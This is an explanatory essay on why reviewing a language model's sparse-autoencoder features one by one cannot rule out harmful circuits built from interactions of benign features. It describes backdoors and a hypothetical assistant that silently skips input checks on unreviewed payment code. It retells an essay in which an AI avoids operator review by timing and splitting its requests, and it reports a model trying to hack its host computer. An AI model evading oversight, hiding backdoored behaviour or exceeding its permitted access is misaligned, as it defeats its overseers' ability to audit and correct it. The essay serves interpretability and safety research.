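# Misaligned computation hidden in interactions among individually benign neural network features

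## Features, circuits and the proposal to review a model feature by feature

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs, by breaking its internal activity into parts and working out what each does. Since about 2022, much of the field has worked with *features*, patterns of internal activity that each stand for one property of the input, such as "text in Arabic" or "mentions the Golden Gate Bridge". Researchers can label a feature and test its effects. Some have hoped to build a safety check using these labels and tests, in which reviewers search all of a model's features for dangerous ones. Such a check might miss misaligned computation (computation serving ends that the developers would reject) if the harm came from how harmless-looking features combine.

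### How a language model computes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds another vector to it. Researchers call this running total the *residual stream*. The numbers the model computes as it processes an input are its *activations*. They change with the input, unlike the model's *weights*, which stay fixed after training.

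Each layer has two parts. *Attention* moves information between tokens, so that the vector at the word "it" can pick up information from the noun that "it" refers to. The *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) works on each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, applies a nonlinear function to every resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The units between the two matrices are the *neurons*. One common nonlinear function, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With a ReLU, one input can determine whether another has any effect, whereas in a purely linear network their effects would always add up. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

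### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Most neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label individually. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) instead treated features as directions in the space of activations. If two features are present with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$ and have directions $W_1$ and $W_2$, the activation is $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2$. They found it hard to define a feature satisfactorily and kept three provisional definitions. Researchers ordinarily use "feature" to mean a direction in a network's activations that they treat as standing for one property.

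A 500-dimensional space has room for only 500 mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. In *superposition*, a network stores more features than it has dimensions. This causes interference, since each active feature looks like a faint activation of its neighbours. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent 20 artificial features in 5 dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually all present, the network kept the five most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was usually absent, the network stored extra ones at oblique angles, and the ReLU filtered out much of the interference. They also trained networks to compute absolute values, and when the inputs were sparse enough, a network with 40 neurons did this for more than 40 features. So superposition is compatible with computation as well as storage, at least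 in toy networks. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much carries over to real networks.

To recover the directions from a real model, researchers train a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) on its activations. This is a small network with a large learned dictionary of directions, and it rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

$$x = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\,d_i + \varepsilon(x)$$

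Here $x$ is the activation, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is the strength of that feature on this input (zero for almost all features), $b$ is a constant vector and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the error, the part that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. The SAE computes each strength as $f_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x + c_i)$. Training adjusts the dictionary to make the average of

$$\|\varepsilon(x)\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

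as small as possible. The first term is the squared error. The second grows with the total strength of the active features and so favours descriptions that use few of them. Neither term measures whether a feature means anything to a human reader.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model of the AI company Anthropic. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% in the error term. This error can matter to the model's behaviour. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, replaced one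 layer's activations in a small model, Pythia-70M, with the SAE's reconstruction. The model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose from 25 to 40.

### Circuits, and how researchers test them

A *circuit* is a set of features and the connections through which they produce a behaviour. *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition*, a commentary on the 2022 paper, gives a simple example in which a cat feature fires only if whisker, tail and triangular-ear features all fire in earlier layers.

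Researchers mostly test such claims by intervening. *Ablation* means removing a feature's contribution to see what changes, and *steering* means adding or amplifying it. In the cat circuit, with all three inputs present, ablating the whisker feature switches the cat feature off. Ablating the tail feature does the same, and ablating both at once does no more than either alone. If $\Delta$ stands for the change that an ablation causes, the *interaction* between features A and B is

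$$\Delta(A,B) - \Delta(A) - \Delta(B),$$

the part of their joint effect that is not the sum of their separate effects. For whiskers and tail it is as large as either single effect, with the opposite sign.

Templeton and colleagues traced a less artificial case. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a sentence that asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and ablated each active feature to see which ones most favoured "Sacramento" over "Albany". The top five stood for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. None of these labels names the answer, though "California" and "capitals" together pick it out. (They call the example somewhat cherry-picked.)

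Some harmful circuits would be active only on rare inputs. A *backdoor* is behaviour that someone has trained a model to show only when a trigger is present, such as a certain phrase in the prompt. Researchers call a model with a harmful backdoor a *sleeper agent*.

### Reviewing features one at a time

Feature review is an audit of a model through its dictionary. The published methods, put together, give a procedure like this:

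1. Train an SAE on the model's activations, at one layer or several.
2. For each feature, collect the texts that activate it most strongly.
3. Label the feature. Cunningham and colleagues automated this step by showing GPT-4 five strongly activating fragments and asking for an explanation. A second model, GPT-3.5, then used the explanation to predict the feature's activations on ten other fragments, and the correlation between predicted and actual activations became the label's score.
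4. Ablate or steer the feature and see whether the model's output changes in the way the label suggests. Cunningham and colleagues ablated a feature that fires on apostrophes and found that this mainly lowered the score of a following "s". Templeton and colleagues fixed a Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum activation, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge.
5. Flag the features that look suspicious and investigate them further.

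Templeton and colleagues had too many features to inspect them all, so they searched for features of interest, mostly using prompts on a chosen topic. Automated labelling could make a fuller review possible, but the labels vary in quality. Labels for the first five features in one of Cunningham and colleagues' dictionaries scored between −0.11 and 0.57, where 1 would mean perfect prediction of the feature's activations.

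### Four meanings of "benign"

A feature that passes review is benign, but the word can mean four things, and a feature can have one of these properties without the others:

- *Benign label*: the name given to the feature describes something harmless.
- *Benign examples*: the texts that activate it are harmless.
- *Benign under ablation*: removing it neither causes nor exposes harmful behaviour on the inputs that the reviewer tries.
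- *Benign under amplification*: turning it up causes no harmful behaviour on those inputs.

A feature's label summarises a handful of examples, usually those that activate it most strongly, and the weaker ones can be about something else. Templeton and colleagues have a feature for transit infrastructure that also fires weakly on mechanics' instructions about which through-holes to use. They were not very worried by this, because the strongest activations have the most effect on behaviour. Still, a reviewer who reads only the strongest examples has not checked whether the label fits the weaker ones.

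Ablating a feature can have the opposite effect from what its label suggests. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a blogger's overview of interpretability, Anthropic studied cases in which its model Claude Mythos Preview tried to hack the computer it was running on, and found active features for security risks and unsafe code. Blocking those features made the model more aggressive. The blog attributes this to the features' role in thoughts that an action was risky and so should not be taken. On this account, a reviewer relying on labels would have flagged features that were restraining the model.

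A feature's label may also fail to predict what amplifying it does. In one of Templeton and colleagues' tests, Claude claimed to have forgotten a word on request, which it cannot do. Amplifying a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas made it reveal the word and say that it could not forget. A search of the labels for "deception" would have missed this feature. Amplification can also exaggerate a feature's risk, because it pushes a model into states that it may never reach by itself. Amplifying a feature for hatred and slurs to twenty times its maximum produced racist screeds, but Templeton and colleagues point out that this does not show the model would produce them in normal operation.

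Templeton and colleagues list several ways they might be misled, including the possibility that a feature's downstream effects differ from what its activating texts suggest. They had seen no evidence of this in 2024. The Mythos case comes close, though the features did concern security and the surprise was whether their effect was protective or harmful.

### The proposal to enumerate features

The hope behind feature review goes back to "The Strategic Picture of Superposition", a section of *Toy Models of Superposition*. Elhage and colleagues wanted a way to be confident that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate. Testing cannot provide this confidence because it covers only the inputs that someone tries. They suggested that a complete list of features would let researchers make claims about all of a model's basic units at once, which would be a significant step towards showing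 that certain kinds of circuit do not exist. Such a list might also help against dangers that nobody had thought to look for.

Superposition makes such a list hard to produce. If a network had no superposition and its features lined up with neurons, one could list the features by listing the neurons. Elhage and colleagues therefore called any method that yields the full list a "solution to superposition". They considered both training models without superposition and finding the feature directions after training, which is the approach SAEs take. Cunningham and colleagues later used the name *enumerative safety* for the goal of using a complete list of features to guarantee that a model won't behave dangerously, and called it an ambitious dream.

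The 2022 paper also notes a limit on what a complete list of features could show. Such a list would make it easy to say that no "deceptive behavior" feature exists, but Elhage and colleagues write that this is not quite what they want, because they expect any model that represents the world to represent bad behaviour as well. A model that can follow the plot of *Othello*, for example, presumably needs some representation of deceit. The better claim, in their words, would be that "all 'deceptive behavior' features do not participate in circuits X, Y and Z." This claim is about connections, so a list of labels is not enough to check it. Elhage and colleagues, who proposed enumeration, therefore framed the safety claim in terms of circuits from the start, with the list of features as a means of establishing it.

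Olah (2023), who co-wrote the 2022 paper, says in the informal note *Interpretability Dreams* that a complete set of features might give researchers something to enumerate over, and so a way to cover all of a model's behaviour "in some sense". He calls this a "vague, highly speculative idea" that depends on solving both superposition and the problem of scale.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* showed that a complete list of a model's features was far off. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, yet the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, and that finding them all with existing methods would take more computing power than training the model had. They also warned against reading much into the features they did find, including those for deception, power-seeking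 and biological weapons, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. A satisfactory analysis would probably require understanding the circuits these features belong to. For instance, one feature fires on discussions of software backdoors and on pictures of hidden cameras, but its existence is no evidence that Claude itself contains a backdoor.

SAEs have since lost some of their standing. Astral Codex Ten describes different teams getting different features from the same model, and features that turned out vaguer than their labels. *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford researcher's blog post, cites the finding that SAEs do worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for steering and concept detection. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher, has criticised the very idea of enumerating features. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion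 of *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* doubted that anyone could rigorously prove the absence of deception circuits, since it is hard to rule out having missed them. Anthropic still used SAE features to investigate Mythos Preview. Better dictionaries would not by themselves settle whether a model is harmless when each of its listed features is.

A model can also use a concept that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a model could specify by combining a feature for large non-capital cities with one for places in New York State. A harmful concept could be specified in the same way.

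Suppose that the dictionary contains every feature that matters to some behaviour and that the error term plays no part in it. This excludes cases where a harmful feature is missing from the dictionary, a different failure that a larger dictionary might fix. Suppose also that a reviewer has tested each feature on a fixed set of inputs and found it benign in all four senses. The fixed set matters most for ablation. Removing one part of a harmful circuit may well stop the harm, but the reviewer will see this only on an input where the harm occurs, and for a backdoor the reviewer must already have the trigger. Can the model still contain a circuit, built entirely from features that passed, that carries out a harmful policy on some other input?

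## Why harmless-looking features do not imply a harmless circuit

As a matter of logic it can, and one neuron is enough to show how. Suppose that a neuron in an MLP reads two features, whose strengths $a$ and $b$ are each 0 (absent) or 1 (present), and computes

$$h=\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1.5).$$

The sum inside the brackets is −1.5 with neither feature present and −0.5 with one present, so the ReLU outputs zero in both cases. With both features present, the sum is 0.5, so the neuron outputs 0.5. If something harmful happens whenever $h$ is above zero, a reviewer who switches on $a$ and $b$ only one at a time will see nothing wrong.

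Any function of two such features has the form

$$f(a,b)=c_0+c_1a+c_2b+c_{12}ab,$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the separate effects of the features and $c_{12}$ is their interaction, as defined earlier. For this neuron, $c_{12}$ is 0.5 and the other three numbers are zero. Switching on one feature at a time measures $c_1$ and $c_2$ and gives no information about $c_{12}$. The separate tests would be enough only in a purely linear network, where $c_{12}$ is always zero.

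### AND, OR and XOR

The neuron above is an AND gate, which is on only when both inputs are present. An OR gate is on when at least one input is present, and an XOR gate when exactly one is. A network can build each of them from a single ReLU and some addition, but they respond differently to the reviewer's tests:

| | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1.5)$ | $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a-b)$ | $a+b-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ |
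| Output with neither, one or both present | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Neither present: effect of adding one | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Both present: effect of removing one | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| Both present: effect of removing both | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Interaction | 0.5 | −1 | −2 |

If a circuit causes harm only when two features are active together, as in an AND gate, adding one feature at a time will not reveal it. Removing one at a time will, but only on a prompt where both features are present and the harm is already happening.

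Strong steering, however, can activate this neuron through one feature alone. With $a$ at ten times its maximum, as in Templeton and colleagues' Golden Gate Bridge test, and $b$ at zero, the neuron outputs 8.5, seventeen times its normal value. Other AND gates would stay off. The function $b-\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$ equals the smaller of its two inputs, so with $b$ at zero it stays at zero however large $a$ becomes. Strong steering can also raise false alarms, which a reviewer would have to distinguish from real ones.

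Removal tests fail on an OR gate. When both features are present, removing either one changes nothing because the other still suffices, so a reviewer might conclude that neither matters. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, compares this to two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. If either child had not thrown, the other's rock would still have broken the bottle, so the usual test of causation implies that neither rock broke it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives the same result in an idealised model. If several components each carry enough signal to flip a decision, inserting any one flips it, but removing any one may not.

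Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe this asymmetry for patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. In their hypothetical circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the two words together. Researchers who start from random words and restore one part of the circuit at a time will find only the neuron. They will also find the head and both words if they instead start from the correct phrase and corrupt one part at a time. Heimersheim and Nanda add that patching results apply only to the kinds of prompt tested.

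Mueller recommends both ablating active features and injecting inactive ones. With suitable prompts, this catches simple AND and OR gates, but it can miss a gate that turns on when at least two of three features are active. If all three are active, ablating one leaves the gate on, and if none are active, injecting one leaves it off. Mueller says that only testing every combination of components would guarantee finding the full mechanism, and that this is intractable.

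XOR looks like the worst case in theory, but for sparse features it is probably a smaller worry than AND. Adding $a$ raises the output by 1 when $b$ is absent and lowers it by 1 when $b$ is present, and adding $b$ has the same effect depending on $a$. If each feature is present in half of the inputs, the average effect of each is zero. A reviewer who averaged over many prompts would then conclude that neither feature affects the output, even though the two together completely determine it. But most SAE features are rare. If $b$ is present in one input in a thousand, the average effect of $a$ is 0.998, which the reviewer will easily see.

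Real networks also don't match these gates exactly. Mueller thought redundancy was very common in trained networks, but he conceded that nobody had yet shown simultaneous redundant causes in a large language model. The effects of different components usually add up, so each one has some detectable effect. Researchers had found backup attention heads, which take over when another head is disabled. Heimersheim and Nanda treat these as leaky OR gates. In one study, the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so disabling the original head still made a detectable difference. Experiments are needed to determine how often trained models contain each kind of gate, and later work has begun to sort circuit connections into AND, OR and additive gates.

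### A harmful policy made of ordinary features

Suppose a coding assistant has one feature for payment code and another, "no reviewer mentioned", that fires on task descriptions that don't name a reviewer. Both often fire on innocent text. A third feature, "skip an input check", fires where code doesn't test the data it receives, which is often the right choice because an earlier function has already tested it. If the neuron $h$ reads the first two features and writes to the third, the assistant will leave out input checks when it writes payment code for a task with no named reviewer, and will otherwise behave normally.

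All three features could pass the review described earlier. Their labels and the texts that activate them are harmless. On a payment prompt that names a reviewer, $h$ is zero, so ablating the features reveals nothing harmful. Amplifying "payment code" in a recipe makes the model write about checkouts. Amplifying "skip an input check" produces code without checks, which is acceptable if the test prompts involve data that other code has already checked. A reviewer might hesitate over that feature, but removing it would make the assistant a worse programmer, because good programmers sometimes leave out redundant checks.

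Ordinary testing of the assistant's code would probably expose the missing checks, because payment work with no named reviewer is common. A third condition, such as the name of a particular client, would make the behaviour much rarer and harder to find.

Nate Soares, an AI alignment researcher, made a similar argument about patterns of reasoning in the essay *Deep Deceptiveness*. He imagines an AI that sends experiments to a laboratory and has been trained to shut down any thought that leads towards deceiving its operators. The AI notices that long instructions bring long delays. The delays happen because the operators are reviewing the instructions, but the AI cannot consider that explanation. It then translates the problem into an abstract graph, a technique that works on many other problems, and finds that it can avoid the delay by waiting for a certain weekday and sending about a dozen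 small requests first. Each of the habits it combines is useful, and none looks deceptive in isolation. Soares argues that training an AI not to recombine such habits would cripple it.

He calls the story unlikely and overly specific, and it isn't evidence that any system works this way. But it suggests a harder case than the coding assistant. The AI in the story assembles its plan over many steps, so a reviewer could not find it by inspecting a fixed gate.

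### How many combinations there are

Testing features together would require a very large number of tests. Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary has 33,554,432 features, which make about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ pairs. At a million tests a second, the pairs alone would take almost 18 years. Only about 12 million of these features fired at least once in a sample of ten million tokens, but even those make about 7.2 × 10¹³ pairs.

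A reviewer could look only at features that are active together. A token with 300 active features, which is more than the average, has 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million triples. Each ablation needs a fresh run of the model. Testing all the pairs on one token is therefore laborious but possible, while testing the triples would take far more compute. Templeton and colleagues often decided which features to ablate by using a linear estimate of each feature's effect, which takes less compute. That estimate would miss the AND gate on an innocent prompt, because the neuron's ReLU is off when only one input is present, making the estimate zero.

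This approach also covers only the combinations that occur in the reviewer's texts. Two independent features that each fire once per thousand tokens will fire together about once per million. Most features are rarer than that. With 300 of 12 million features active on an average token, the average feature fires about once in 40,000 tokens, and two such features, if independent, would fire together about once in 1.6 billion. A sample of ten million tokens would have less than a 1% chance of containing an example.

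These figures are only a guide, because real features are not independent. Two features for kinds of code will coincide far more often than calculated, and two for unrelated topics perhaps less often. Off-topic activations, like those of the transit feature, add to the uncertainty. According to *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of notes on Templeton and colleagues' work, the Golden Gate Bridge feature is mostly active on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. Such activations could help to open a gate that no one would suspect from the feature's label.

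The totals overstate the work in that most pairs of features do not feed into any gate. A reviewer who could identify the pairs that do could ignore the rest.

### Could the combination become a feature of its own?

A defender of feature review can reply that reviewers don't need to search through trillions of pairs, because the network already combines the pairs that matter. The gate's output is itself a feature at the next layer, and a large enough dictionary would have an entry for "payment code that nobody will review". The reviewer would amplify that feature, see the model leave out input checks, and flag it.

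This is a serious objection, and there is evidence that combinations do become features. Mueller traced the inputs to a feature in Pythia-70M that helps the model continue sequences such as "1, 2, 3". Features for particular numbers fed into features for sequences of numbers, which fed into features for increasing sequences. Each of these intermediate combinations had its own dictionary entry, which Mueller could label by hand. Features also become more specific in larger dictionaries. A single San Francisco feature in Templeton and colleagues' smallest dictionary became two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

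In some settings, SAE training even favours combinations over the features that make them up. Two perpendicular features of strength 1 add 2 to the training penalty on total strength if the dictionary lists them separately, but a single entry for their sum adds only √2, or about 1.4. *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives the example of a model that represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. An SAE with four entries will learn one for each kind of object, because only one then needs to be active at a time. It will do so even if the model's later layers use colour and shape separately.

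*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) tested this on networks with two hidden dimensions. Each example in the data combined one feature from each of two pairs. In the first experiment, the two features in an example always had the same strength. Only one of five sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained with the same settings recovered even one true feature, and everything else the SAEs learned was a combination. When the strengths varied independently, the SAEs learned the combinations even more cleanly. Anders and colleagues then let features appear alone 75% of the time. The SAEs found the true features more often, but still not reliably.

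These toy results are about common combinations, though. Two colours and two shapes give four features and four combinations, but a thousand of each give 2,000 features and a million combinations, most of them rare. Anders and colleagues expected SAEs to learn the true features when the sets were large, but had not yet tested this.

Templeton and colleagues' search for features representing chemical elements, cities, animals and foods also suggests that rarer concepts are less likely to have a feature. A dictionary with $N$ alive features was more likely than not to have a feature for a concept if the concept's frequency was above a threshold slightly below one in $N$ tokens. If the same rule holds for combinations, their largest dictionary would probably have an entry for a pair that coincides once in a million tokens, but it would need more than a hundred times as many alive features for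 a pair that coincides once in 1.6 billion. Even if the dictionary had an entry for such a rare pair, the entry would probably not fire in the ten-million-token sample, so it would count as dead and a reviewer would have no examples from which to label it.

Making the dictionary wider would not solve this, because an SAE with enough entries could learn one for each item in its data. It could memorise the nine coloured shapes even when the model itself used six features. Lewis Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, discusses this problem in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. He compares it to a Borges character with a perfect memory who gives every number its own name and so misses the purpose of a number system. A reviewer with such a dictionary would be close to testing the model one input at a time, which enumerating features was meant to avoid.

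### Combinations with no feature, or a harmless one

In the coding assistant, the gate's output doesn't have its own direction, contrary to the objection's assumption. The neuron writes directly to the "skip an input check" feature, so an SAE trained on the residual stream would show only that this familiar feature is active. A dictionary trained on the neurons might still identify the gate.

Finding the directions that a model uses becomes harder if the computation involves many neurons. The Apollo Research essay describes a hypothetical MLP with 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 functions, each using ten neurons. For each function, perhaps only one direction in the ten-dimensional space of its neurons matters to later layers, and that direction cannot be identified from the activations alone. An SAE would probably find other directions that looked somewhat meaningful. The essay does not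 demonstrate this in a trained language model, and the argument applies mainly to dictionaries trained on only one layer's activations. The essay suggests using information from several layers, or from the weights, to find the right directions.

Harm could also come from many small contributions. Suppose 200 features each raise the score of a harmful next token by 0.02. Removing one changes the odds of that token by about 2%, which a reviewer would probably ignore. Together they raise the score by 4 and multiply the odds by about 55. The effects on the score add up, so this is not strictly an interaction, and a reviewer who recorded every small effect could find the total. But, as Mueller points out, researchers often set an arbitrary threshold and leave anything below it out of the circuit.

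Now suppose that the dictionary does have an entry for "payment code that nobody will review". The label describes an ordinary situation, and a good assistant should recognise it, if only to take more care. The harm comes from the connection between this feature and "skip an input check". If the feature led to "add an input check" instead, it would make the assistant safer. A commenter on the Apollo Research essay similarly argues that a whole model with identical weights might be safe when applied to one set of problems and unsafe when applied to another.

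The reviewer could still find the problem by amplifying the new feature on a range of coding prompts and seeing the checks disappear. Steering would then reveal a problem that the labels had missed, which I think is the best case for the defender.

However, that test examines the feature's effect on the rest of the circuit, and it works only if the prompts include code where the missing checks matter.

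Checking connections one at a time is also not enough to show what a whole chain does, because effects do not always carry from one end to the other. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. The boulder made him duck, and ducking saved his life, but the boulder did not save his life. Similarly, one feature may strongly affect a second, and the second may strongly affect the output, while the first has little effect on the output.

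### What features may leave out

Smith accepts that networks represent many things as directions, but doubts that a list of feature directions, however long, would completely describe a model if each had a meaning people can understand in isolation.

One of Smith's examples is a loop counter, which tracks how many times a step in a program has run. A network might have a direction for such a counter, but it need not correspond to anything in the input or output, so the texts that activate it would explain little. A reviewer would have to understand the procedure that uses it. Smith saw a milder case in small Pythia models, where several features acted as noun-number features in a grammatical circuit, though their strongest examples suggested more specific roles.

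Smith's other examples involve knowledge with no corresponding direction. A chess-playing network has to follow the rule for how a knight moves, but it may have no feature for that rule, only circuits and heuristics that together produce legal moves. He calls such knowledge tacit, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He also points to bacteria, which pursue reproductive success effectively without representing it as a goal. If a model pursued a harmful goal in this way, even a complete list of its features would not include the goal.

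Tacit knowledge is a bigger problem for a reviewer than the loop counter. The reviewer could mark the loop counter as unexplained and investigate it, but tacit knowledge may leave nothing on the list to investigate. However, Smith gives no example of a language model with a tacit harmful goal. His clearest example of tacit computation is AlphaZero, a game-playing system that chooses moves partly by searching through possible continuations, and he says he would be fairly surprised to find a literal search of that kind inside a language model's weights.

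A reviewer who clears a model by inspecting its features must assume that every harmful combination has its own direction in a layer the dictionary covers. The combination must also be common enough for the SAE to learn it, and its harm must show up on the prompts the reviewer tries. In a comment on his essay, Smith describes the underlying hypothesis more broadly, as implying that one can usefully break down any mechanism into directions with specific functions.

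A single AND gate is enough to show that feature review cannot guarantee safety. The claim that real models contain such circuits also assumes that training would produce them. This is less likely for rare combinations, because training has few chances to shape the model's response to a combination that occurs once in billions of tokens. An attacker could avoid this problem by putting the trigger into the training data many times. A harmful policy that arose by accident would probably have to generalise from more common situations, and we cannot infer how likely that is from the logic of gates.

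## Mathematical results on packing and finding combinations of features

There are theorems about how many such gates a network has room for and how hard it would be to find the harmful ones. They concern idealised networks, and many describe what happens as the number of features grows without limit, so they are a better guide to scaling than to any particular model.

### How many AND gates fit in one layer

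Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) proved in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that a single MLP layer can compute the AND of every pair of features with far fewer neurons than pairs, provided that the number of features is large enough and only a few are active at once. For ten thousand features, using a separate neuron for each pair would take 49,995,000 neurons.

In one construction, each neuron takes a random subset of the features as input and outputs the number that are active minus one, or zero if none is active. It fires when at least two of its features are active, but its output doesn't indicate which ones. To read the AND of features A and B, one averages the outputs of the neurons that have both as inputs.

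Suppose that there are 10,000 neurons and that each reads a random 5% of the features. A typical pair of features, A and B, then shares about 25 neurons. If only A and B are active, all 25 neurons output 1, so their average is 1. If A is active with two unrelated features and B is absent, the average is about 0.1, which is close enough to zero. With twenty unrelated features instead of two, the average is about 1, the same as when A and B are both active, so the construction needs sparse features.

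To state the theorem, let $a(x)$ be the layer's output on input $x$, and let $f(x)$ be 1 if both features of a pair are present and 0 otherwise. For every pair there is a vector $r$ such that

$$|r\cdot a(x)-f(x)|<\varepsilon$$

on every input with at most $s$ active features, where $s$ stays fixed as the number of features $m$ grows. If each feature arrives on its own input line, the layer needs $d=\tilde O(1/\varepsilon^2)$ neurons. The tilde hides powers of $\log m$. If the features arrive in superposition, the theorem gives $\tilde O(\sqrt m/\varepsilon^2)$, while the abstract gives the larger figure of $\tilde O(m^{2/3})$. Both grow much more slowly than the number of pairs, which is about $m^2/2$.

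However, the hidden logarithmic factors are large. The proof for separate input lines uses a width proportional to $(\log m)^8/\varepsilon^2$. For 10,000 features, $(\log m)^8$ alone is about 52 million, so at that size the proof does not guarantee using fewer neurons than one per pair. The width is this large partly because the theorem has to cover every pair, while the 5% example describes an average one. Some pairs share too few neurons, or share too many of them with a third feature.

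Later work has made the limits more precise. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) claims the first lower bounds on computing in superposition, in a setting where the inputs, neurons and outputs are all in superposition. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, found sharp thresholds for a related problem: how many dimensions a vector needs if a separate threshold unit for each pair is to read that pair's AND from it. They assume random feature directions and exactly $k$ active features out of $m$, chosen at random. When $\log k$ is small compared with $\log m$, the answer lies between $2k\log m$ and $16k\log m$. It depends on whether one tunes the units' thresholds and on how one counts errors. With tuned thresholds, all the outputs are probably correct once the width exceeds about

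$$k\left(3\sqrt{2\log k}+\sqrt{2\log(m-k)}\right)^2.$$

For a dictionary as large as Templeton and colleagues' largest, with 300 features active, the formula gives about 77,000 dimensions. It is only a first approximation at this size, and it limits the width of the vector but not the number of neurons, since every pair still has its own unit. But it does show that a later neuron could act on almost any combination of features, even if the network has no direction dedicated to that combination.

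Li and colleagues also found that errors cluster. The gates share features, so if interference makes one absent feature look present, many of the gates that read it can misfire together.

### How faint a gate can be

In the example with 10,000 neurons and 10,000 features, each neuron takes input from about 500 features and so contributes to the readings for roughly 125,000 pairs. Deleting one neuron lowers the reading for any of those pairs by about 4%. A reviewer examining neurons individually would see each one respond to thousands of unrelated combinations, and would have little reason to connect any neuron with a particular harmful combination.

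The interference in each reading is at most about $1/\sqrt d$, again ignoring logarithms, or 0.01 for 10,000 neurons. So in principle, a gate could be much weaker than a typical feature and still exceed the interference by enough for later layers to use it.

To compute longer chains of gates, Hänni and colleagues alternate the AND layers with layers that remove accumulated errors. A network of width $d$ can then emulate circuits with roughly $d^{1.5}$ gates per layer. Error correction would make a reviewer's job harder, because it would also undo small changes the reviewer made to a feature. Steering might have no visible effect until it was strong enough to overcome the correction. Hänni and colleagues cite weak evidence of error correction in the language model GPT-2 small, whose output barely changes when researchers move its activations slightly.

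A further theorem shows that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already represents all the pairwise ANDs before any training. This makes combinations easier to detect, but reading "payment code with no reviewer" from a model's activations does not show that the model uses this combination. Training would not have to build the gate from nothing, since it could strengthen a connection from neurons that already carry the signal, but it would still need examples that rewarded doing so.

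These results assume that features are either on or off and that few are on at once. Hänni and colleagues think it plausible that real networks also use many-valued or dense features, and they acknowledge that their whole view of computation "could turn out to be thoroughly confused". I put more weight on the general finding that sparse combinations can share neurons than on any of the exponents.

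### Searching for a circuit

Even if a harmful circuit is present, finding it may take too much computation. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) classifies many of the questions an interpretability researcher might ask about multilayer perceptrons by how the time needed to answer them grows with network size.

It is NP-hard to decide whether a network contains a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces the network's output by itself. No known method always answers this question in time bounded by a power of the network's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

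Suppose a network has a hundred units, all active on the current input, and a set of OR gates that each read several of them. The output is on only if every OR gate is on. To find the smallest circuit, a reviewer must find the fewest units that keep every OR gate on. This is the hitting-set problem, which is NP-hard. There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose ten units out of a hundred. Some methods avoid trying them all, but no known method is fast in every case.

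Finding a circuit with no unnecessary units is much easier than finding the smallest one. The reviewer can remove the hundred units one at a time, restoring any unit whose removal changes the output. After a hundred runs, every remaining unit is necessary. But the result may be far larger than the smallest circuit, and removing the units in a different order may produce a different circuit.

Adolfi and colleagues also report that finding neurons that respond to a given concept is tractable. This is awkward for feature review because finding units that respond to "payment code" is easier than finding which circuits those units take part in, and the safety claim that Elhage and colleagues wanted concerns the circuits.

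Testing a proposed circuit on one prompt takes a single run, but establishing that it matches the model on all possible inputs is harder. Even for a network of logic gates, deciding whether any input turns the output on is the satisfiability problem, which is also NP-hard. A reviewer who has found the gate in the coding assistant could face the same difficulty in deciding whether any realistic prompt opens it.

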